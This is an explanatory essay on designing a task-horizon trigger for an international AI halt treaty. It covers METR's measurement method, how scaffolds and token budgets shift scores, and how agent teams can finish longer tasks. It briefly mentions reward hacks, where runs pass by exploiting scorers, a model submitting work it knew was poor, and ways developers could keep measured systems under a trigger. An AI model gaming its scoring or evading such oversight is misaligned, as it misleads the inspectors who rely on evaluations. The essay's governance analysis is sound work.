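# Models, scaffolded systems or agent teams: what a task-horizon trigger in an AI halt treaty should measure

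## What is a task horizon, and how would a treaty use one to halt AI development?

An AI's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. When no rate is given, the convention is 50%. An AI with a task horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon does not measure how long the AI itself runs, and the AI is usually several times faster than the person on tasks it completes.

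METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in its present form in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper put the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at two seconds and that of o3, a 2025 model, at 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months. By early 2026, METR's estimate for the newest model had reached about twelve hours.

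The task horizon could be used to decide when to stop AI development because it has risen so steadily and is measured in units anyone understands. A halt treaty is an agreement between states to stop developing more capable AI, either immediately or when a measured condition, called the trigger, is met. A horizon trigger would require the parties to halt once the task horizon passes a fixed length. The treaty would have to specify whether to measure a trained network, the network with the software around it, or a team of copies sharing a job, because each can yield a different number.

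### How METR arrives at the number

METR begins with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170. The shortest take a person about three seconds and involve finding a single fact, such as which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster.

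Next, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow worker raises less than an ordinary average. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

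Then the AI takes the same tasks. METR puts a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a working loop, and runs it on each task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the system may process, and is scored as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", runs that pass by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs over a week or two.

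What remains is to turn a thousand passes and failures into one length. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ( β × (ln h − ln t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means choosing h and β to match the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is called the 50% horizon.

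Suppose the fit gives a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. For a one-hour task, ln 4 − ln 1 is 1.39, and the curve gives an 80% chance of success. For a 16-hour task, the difference is −1.39 and the chance is 20%. The system's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In real systems, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

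The smooth curve hides some variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

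### What the hours stand for

Much of what a treaty could do with the figure depends on two points in METR's account. The first is that the horizon measures serial labour, meaning steps done one after another, each depending on what came before. A January note on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors (METR 2026) defines the horizon of AI models as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". Ten people who each work for an hour side by side do ten hours of labour, but only one hour of serial labour.

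The other is a rule about what counts as a task. METR wants coherent units of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". Under this rule, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is also a short task repeated many times, because the text could be divided among many workers or many copies of an AI. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

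Without that rule, a pocket calculator would have a horizon of centuries. But the rule depends on what "trivially" means. Most large projects fall between the thousand maths problems and the debugging job. They can be divided, but planning the split and fitting the parts together takes some effort. The rule excludes tasks that anyone could split, but it leaves open how to treat a task that only a good organiser could split, and a team of AI agents may come to include a good organiser.

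A task horizon also depends on who is timed. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times. A system with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would therefore have a horizon of roughly 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers'.

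### How long a horizon anyone can measure

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The collection has too few long tasks, so once a system passes nearly all of them, there are no failures at the far end to constrain the curve.

Estimates below that ceiling were already very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and more of them have human completion times that were estimated rather than measured.

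METR has since expanded its task collection. It published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. The 16-hour ceiling may therefore have risen. Models did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

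Timing people on long tasks is expensive and will remain so. Timing two people on each of fifty two-month tasks would take nearly 17 years of skilled work. Evaluators will probably have to estimate most task lengths in that range, and a party to a treaty can dispute an estimate more easily than a measured time.

Two independent re-analyses help show how reliable a single horizon figure is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed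 by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another.

Kwa and colleagues had already written that they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model. That is good enough for forecasting, but a trigger compares one system's horizon with a fixed threshold, so it depends on the less reliable of the two quantities.

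The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That would put the 50% horizon on those tasks at a few hours at most, well below METR's figures for the leading models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real company work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests. METR's chart had Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours at the same success rate. Naam is a critic of fast forecasts, and in-house tasks are messy partly because of how staff write their requests. Still, the discrepancy is large enough that a treaty would have to name the task collection used to measure the horizon.

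### From a number to a trigger

The most detailed horizon trigger in print is only an annex to a 2026 forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The post criticizes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. At the framework's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A system reaches that level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

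The post objects that this line comes too late, since about three years' worth of progress at the old pace could happen before it applied. It also objects that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement, and that OpenAI alone judges whether it has crossed the line. A further clause lets the company relax its safeguards, under conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. These complaints have become more pressing. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet the "High" level for self-improvement, the one below Critical.

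The post instead proposes a halt when METR's 50% horizon crosses two months, as determined by an independent body. It chose that length because a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The post calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and says the idea's value is in committing to something concrete beforehand. A commenter argued for stopping now, and the reply was that people will accept a future red line more readily than an immediate halt.

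The "two months" in the trigger could mean working time or calendar time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, which makes the trigger 334 hours, about 21 times METR's 16-hour ceiling. In calendar time, two months is about 1,460 hours. The post assumes that horizons double every three and a half months and predicts roughly two years' notice. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would reach 334 hours in about 17 months and 1,460 hours in about 24, so the choice between working and calendar time would shift the halt by more than half a year.

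The error bars matter more. If the interval around a two-month estimate were proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it would run from less than one working month to about eleven. A party that wanted to continue development and one that wanted to halt it could cite opposite ends of that range, so a usable clause would have to specify in advance which figure counts.

It is also unclear what a two-month horizon means. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work that people do requires collaboration, according to METR's January note. The note leaves open whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone, because METR has no tasks that would settle the question. People often work in groups on tasks as long as the proposed trigger's horizon, which weakens the case for assuming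 that the AI compared with them must be a single system.

Even so, a horizon is probably easier for outsiders to measure than the other capability lines that companies have drawn. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's line is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that the threshold "has already been crossed". To judge a speed-up, an outsider needs a company's private records and a theory of what caused the change. Measuring a horizon requires access to the system and a set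 of tasks, which an inspectorate could plausibly obtain.

None of these lines binds a state. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an example treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft limits training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that chips perform). Its *Article IV*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and runs that use more than 10^23 FLOP in post-training, the later stage that refines a trained model. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand to a new international body, the ISIA, which may monitor the run and demand copies of the model. If the monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the ISIA can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs.

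MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. The MIRI team would ideally limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what an AI can do until someone has trained it, and by then containment may be impossible. Developers can calculate a run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can check the chips. This is a serious objection to relying on a horizon trigger alone. A partial answer is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, so that the first system to cross it is not yet dangerous. The margin needed depends on how fast horizons grow and how well they can be measured.

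Computing limits also leave a gap, which MIRI partly concedes when it says that researchers poorly understand how computing used in post-training, or while a model is in use, affects performance. The agreement would also let people keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit. A better scaffold or a larger team of agents could make such a model more capable without any training run for the ISIA to inspect.

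The two proposals fit together fairly well. Article IV provides an inspectorate with the power to order a halt, but it sets no horizon figure and leaves the inspectors to judge what is "worrisome". A horizon like the one in the forum post, which is not part of any treaty, could define that word, provided the clause also specifies what the inspectors should test.

### Three things that could have a horizon

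A model is like an engine, and a scaffolded system is like a delivery van built around it. An engine on a test bench has no range, but a van does, and the trip length at which half of its trips fail corresponds to the task horizon. A larger fuel tank and a better gearbox increase the range without any change to the engine. An agent team is like a haulage firm, which can send a parcel farther than any of its vans can go by handing it from one van to the next at depots. But a thousand one-mile deliveries don't add up to a thousand-mile trip, however many vans take part.

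The engine corresponds to the *model*, the trained network that turns input into output and has no tools or working loop of its own. The van corresponds to the *scaffolded system*, one model running in one stated scaffold that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The firm corresponds to the *agent team*, in which several instances of the same model or of different models divide up a task and combine the results.

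METR's chart labels each horizon with a model's name, but every recent figure measures a model running in a scaffold that METR chose after trials on a small set of practice tasks. The two-month proposal does not specify whether to measure a model, a scaffolded system or a team of agents. Because it relies on METR's number, it would in practice measure one scaffolded system at a time.

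## How much does the scaffold change the measured horizon?

METR uses different scaffolds for different models. It measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold named ReAct and that of GPT-5 in a more elaborate one, Triframe. In a different scaffold, either model would pass some of the tasks it failed and fail some it passed, which would change its horizon. Researchers spent much of 2026 measuring how much results change when only the scaffold changes, and found differences ranging from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points.

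### METR's two scaffolds

ReAct is a bare loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Triframe adds deliberation before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose next actions in parallel, and several more compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

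A Triframe run therefore uses many instances of one model, but they don't divide up the task. They all consider the same next step and a single thread of work moves forward, so Triframe is a scaffolded system and not an agent team. A treaty clause would have to draw that line carefully. If it defined a team as any system with more than one model instance, METR's published horizon for GPT-5 would count as a team's horizon.

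METR has never presented its scaffolds as the best possible, and Kwa and colleagues called their horizons reasonable lower bounds. Starace points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) that they spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models they tested and put less effort into the rest.

### METR's comparison with the commercial scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a coding scaffold tuned to its own models, Claude Code and Codex respectively. If these were much better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds, the chart would understate what the models can do. In February 2026 METR tested this on its newer task collection by comparing Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its existing runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its existing runs of GPT-5 in Triframe. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code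 is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR tested the difference with a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and recomputes both horizons each time. Claude Code produced a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex produced a longer horizon than Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

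The transcripts suggest some reasons. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering to save the changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its own four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that did not print the answers.

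METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had been held back by too few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit, so METR reran that pairing with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary horizon barely changed.

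The test makes a large advantage for the commercial scaffolds unlikely, at least for these two models, but a moderate one is still possible. METR describes its versions of Claude Code and Codex as rough around the edges, and expects that extra instructions not to give up early would help somewhat. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 built for the Codex scaffold, though it doubts that using that model would have more than doubled the horizon. Even a factor of two would matter to a treaty, since the trend takes a whole doubling period to produce an increase of that size.

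In preliminary runs, METR also found that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

### From percentage points to hours

Most scaffold studies report a change in the share of tasks that a system solves, but a horizon trigger is set in hours. The logistic curve that METR fits to its results converts one into the other, and the conversion depends on the curve's slope.

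On METR's original task collection, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer is almost eleven times the shorter, a wider gap than the four- to six-fold gaps that Kwa and colleagues reported. On the logistic curve, success reaches 80% where β × (ln h − ln t) equals ln 4, so the slope is

β = ln 4 / ln (289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

Suppose a better scaffold lifts Opus 4.5's success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes from 50% to 60%. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5, so the log-odds rise by ln 1.5, or 0.405. If the slope stays the same, the logarithm of the horizon rises by 0.405 / 0.585 = 0.693, or ln 2, so the horizon doubles to 9 hours 38 minutes. With a slope of 1, the same ten-point gain would lengthen the horizon by only half.

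| Success on tasks as long as the old horizon | Horizon multiplied by (slope 0.585) | Horizon multiplied by (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 55% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 64% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 78% | 8.7 | 3.5 |

A gain of a few points, which most software teams would consider routine, can therefore lengthen a horizon by a fifth or more. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the two-month proposal assumed, a scaffold that doubles the horizon brings the trigger forward by three and a half months. The conversion also assumes that a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on short and long tasks. A scaffold that mainly improves memory would help more with long tasks, so the true horizon would rise further than the table shows.

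### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold (or "harness") often determines more of the score than the model does. A model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold includes in its next input, so the scaffold strongly affects whether a system recovers from a failed command or loses track of its goal after many steps.

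Part of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to real software. Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of it in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points, while six leading models in the standardized scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. The paper also cites a smaller benchmark on which scores in two scaffolds differed by 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for OpenAI's o4-mini. According to the paper, a grid of comparable models and scaffolds tested on long tasks would refute the thesis if scores varied more between models than between scaffolds.

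Two large studies have since tested many models in more than one scaffold, and both found that the choice of model affected results more than the choice of scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant from conflicting messages, for 53,100 runs in total. Model scores averaged over scaffolds ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while scaffold scores averaged over models ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in both a common scaffold and its developer's own. The estimated model effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the scaffold effects.

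These grids include weak models as well as strong ones, so they don't refute a claim about models of similar ability. Koc and colleagues' table gives that claim some support. The three leading models had average scores within 1.1 points of one another, yet GPT-6 Astra ranged from 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in a scaffold called Pi. Muse Wonder Full, a mid-ranking model, went from 38.1% to 56.0% between the same two scaffolds. The scaffold averages are similar because a scaffold that hurts one model helps another, and the gains and losses cancel. They would not cancel for a trigger, which applies to one system at a time.

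Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from how good the weaker scaffold was. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Nanobot was the worst scaffold for six of the ten models. Without it, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring model, falls from 6.6 points to 3.3. A study that includes a poor scaffold will therefore report a larger effect than one that compares only good scaffolds.

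How well a scaffold is connected to the benchmark also matters. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An inspector who tested a model in a badly connected scaffold could report a horizon many times too short.

Run-to-run noise explains another part of the disagreement. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and then reran every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators estimated would take a human more than an hour, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%. On the larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences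 between pairs of scaffolds were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Most other studies run each combination only once or twice. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same system differed by up to six points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about four points by chance. The smaller gaps in Yao and colleagues' single-run results are close to that size, but the larger ones are hard to explain by chance.

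Liu and Han did find some scaffold effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its response. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. He compared ReAct with two scaffolds that separate planning from acting, one of them loosely modelled on Triframe. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and the gap was 14 points when Starace counted them as wrong answers.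 GPT-5.5's score changed by only about 6 points. Starace's ReAct baseline had different tools from the other two scaffolds, and he ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that cannot reason at length before it acts probably gains more from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the 28-point gap may overstate the effect in a normal configuration.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark.

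None of these tasks is close to two months long. Only three of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues are right that scaffolds matter through memory and error recovery, the effect should grow with task length. Nobody has measured it at the lengths a treaty would need.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives published SWE-bench scores that fit this prediction. Depending on the scaffold, scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. With a slope of 1, the GPT-4o spread is a factor of 2.1 in horizon and the Opus spread a factor of 1.3, so the narrowing isn't only due to scores nearing the top of the scale. Yao and colleagues also found that higher-scoring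 models varied less in average score. But Starace's own data contradicted his prediction, since Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. In Koc and colleagues' results, GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leaders, moved by 11.5 points.

For a recent model on coding tasks of a few hours, switching between competent scaffolds usually changes the score by 5 points or less, which is a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4 in horizon. A poor match between model and scaffold can lower the score by 8 to 14 points and the horizon by a factor of up to 2.7.

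### How much text the system may process

A scaffold also determines how many tokens a system spends, up to a limit set by evaluators. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much that limit matters. They ran six models on five benchmarks in one shared ReAct-style scaffold and added the institute's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed far more tokens than evaluators normally do and let models submit repeated answers.

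The larger token budgets helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, but with only 12 problems the uncertainty was nearly as large as the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, evaluators had already set a generous limit of 16 million tokens, and raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

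On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores partly depend on where the limit was set. Because newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets than older ones, a fixed, modest budget understates progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of computing used and compare models at matched budgets over a wide range. A horizon in a treaty is therefore incomplete unless it states the token budget as well as the scaffold.

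Equal budgets still favor some scaffolds over others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and passed 50% of tasks, while Goose used 28,000 and passed 48%. A limit of 100,000 tokens per task might have little effect on Goose but greatly reduce OpenCode's pass rate.

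Part of the 40-fold gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its own token records. They found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on some models, and three to four times as much on another. Even where the difference is small, a trigger that set a token budget but didn't specify a scaffold would let developers get more work out of the same budget by using a more efficient scaffold.

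### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The clearest recent case of two scaffolds producing very different scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, in two scaffolds.

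ARC Prize's Standard scaffold is minimal and the same for every company's models, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The other scaffold, Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra's best score was 62.7% in Standard, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. Those scores came from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in Standard and 99.9% in Provider Adapter.

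More computing does not explain the gap. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with Standard. A system that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to work out the rules of the game again from its own notes.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's score as 99.9%. The news site TNW later reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, including TNW, had compared this score with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved with the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the same scaffold, still a very large advance.

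ARC Prize now reports both scores for each model because they serve different purposes. The Standard score compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter score indicates what a model can do with its developer's own support. Treaty drafters have to choose between the same two purposes when they set a trigger. A halt is meant to respond to what a system can do, which favors using the higher score, but the Standard score makes it easier to treat developers alike. The 37-point gap can't be converted into a horizon because the puzzles have no human task lengths in the sense METR uses. Still, losing earlier reasoning could well handicap a model more over weeks of work than over a short game.

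### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

The discussion so far assumes that an evaluator can swap the scaffold while the model stays fixed. In practice, the boundary between the two has become hard to find, and it moves in both directions.

Sometimes the scaffold does work that people credit to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-collection benchmark on which two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100 and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, turned pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing left to do. The scoring program also checked the form of the answer but not its accuracy. When the researchers gave those jobs to the model and scored the answers for accuracy, the scores of eight models ranged from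 zero to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. A task horizon measured with such a scaffold would mostly reflect what the scaffold can do, not what the model can do.

Developers also train models on records of work in a particular scaffold, and the models absorb its habits. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models tuned this way lost as much as 29 points in another scaffold, while untuned models varied far less. Koc and colleagues' results may show a milder case of this. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.3 points lower in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10.4 points lower. But both did about as well in the three independent scaffolds as in Codex. The cause may be how Claude Code handles other companies' models, which it reaches through a compatibility layer, according to Liu and Han. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its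 models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0% in Claude Code and 65.3% in Hermes, an independent scaffold.

Delegation has also started to move from the scaffold into the model. Apodex (2026), a developer of AI agents, reports that it trained its Apodex 1.1 model to split up objectives, hand parts to other agents, merge results as they arrive and change the plan. It tests the model in ReAct to see what it can do with little support, and in its own Agent Team system to see what coordination adds. These are the company's own claims, but the method is easy to copy. After such training, the model's weights contain the ability to organize a team, and the scaffold mainly has to start the other agents and pass messages between them.

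OpenAI has built the same ability into the interface customers use to access its models. In a July 2026 post on GPT-5.6, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists a Multi-agent feature that lets the model "spin up subagents for parallel, focused work". An evaluator could run GPT-5.6 in ReAct with that feature on and record a single agent taking one step at a time, even though subagents outside the evaluator's scaffold did much of the work.

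## How can agents with short horizons finish a long task?

A team of AI agents can sometimes finish a task much longer than any of its members could finish alone, even when every member is the same model. The team splits the task into steps short enough that an agent usually gets each one right, then gives each step to several agents so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. If this works on the tasks a treaty is concerned with, a developer could keep every scaffolded system below a horizon trigger and still complete tasks above it.

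### Why one agent fails

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't undo a mistake. Its chance of getting every step right is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. The chance falls to 50% at 69 steps, which is in effect the agent's 50% horizon counted in steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate has a horizon ten times as long, 693 steps. For a 50% chance of completing a million steps, an agent could make no more than about one error per 1.5 million steps on average.

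Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they can do better than this. But their error rate tends to rise as they work, because a model's accuracy falls as the text it has read and written builds up in its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks step by step in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As the tasks grew longer, most failures came to involve bad plans or lost information, such as forgetting a constraint from the original instructions.

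Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its error rate per step rises from about 1% with a fresh context to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. At those rates it would complete 100 transactions without an error about once in 50,000 attempts. If instead each agent handles five transactions and writes a short summary for a fresh successor, a relay of 20 agents succeeds about 16% of the time, even with a 2% chance that any given summary loses something essential.

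Those figures are illustrative, but the paper also reports results from a ledger task. The relay beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. The paper also explains why some theorists reach the opposite conclusion. Tran and Kiela argued that a single agent with the same token budget should beat a team that passes summaries, because a summary can lose information but never add any. That argument assumes that an agent uses a long context as well as a short one.

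With a 16% chance of finishing each hundred transactions, a relay alone would almost never finish a thousand. To finish longer tasks, a team also has to catch its errors before they spread.

### One agent per step, and a vote on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completes a long task by giving each agent a single step and only the information that step needs. The agent returns an action and a description of the new state, which MAKER passes to the agents working on the next step.

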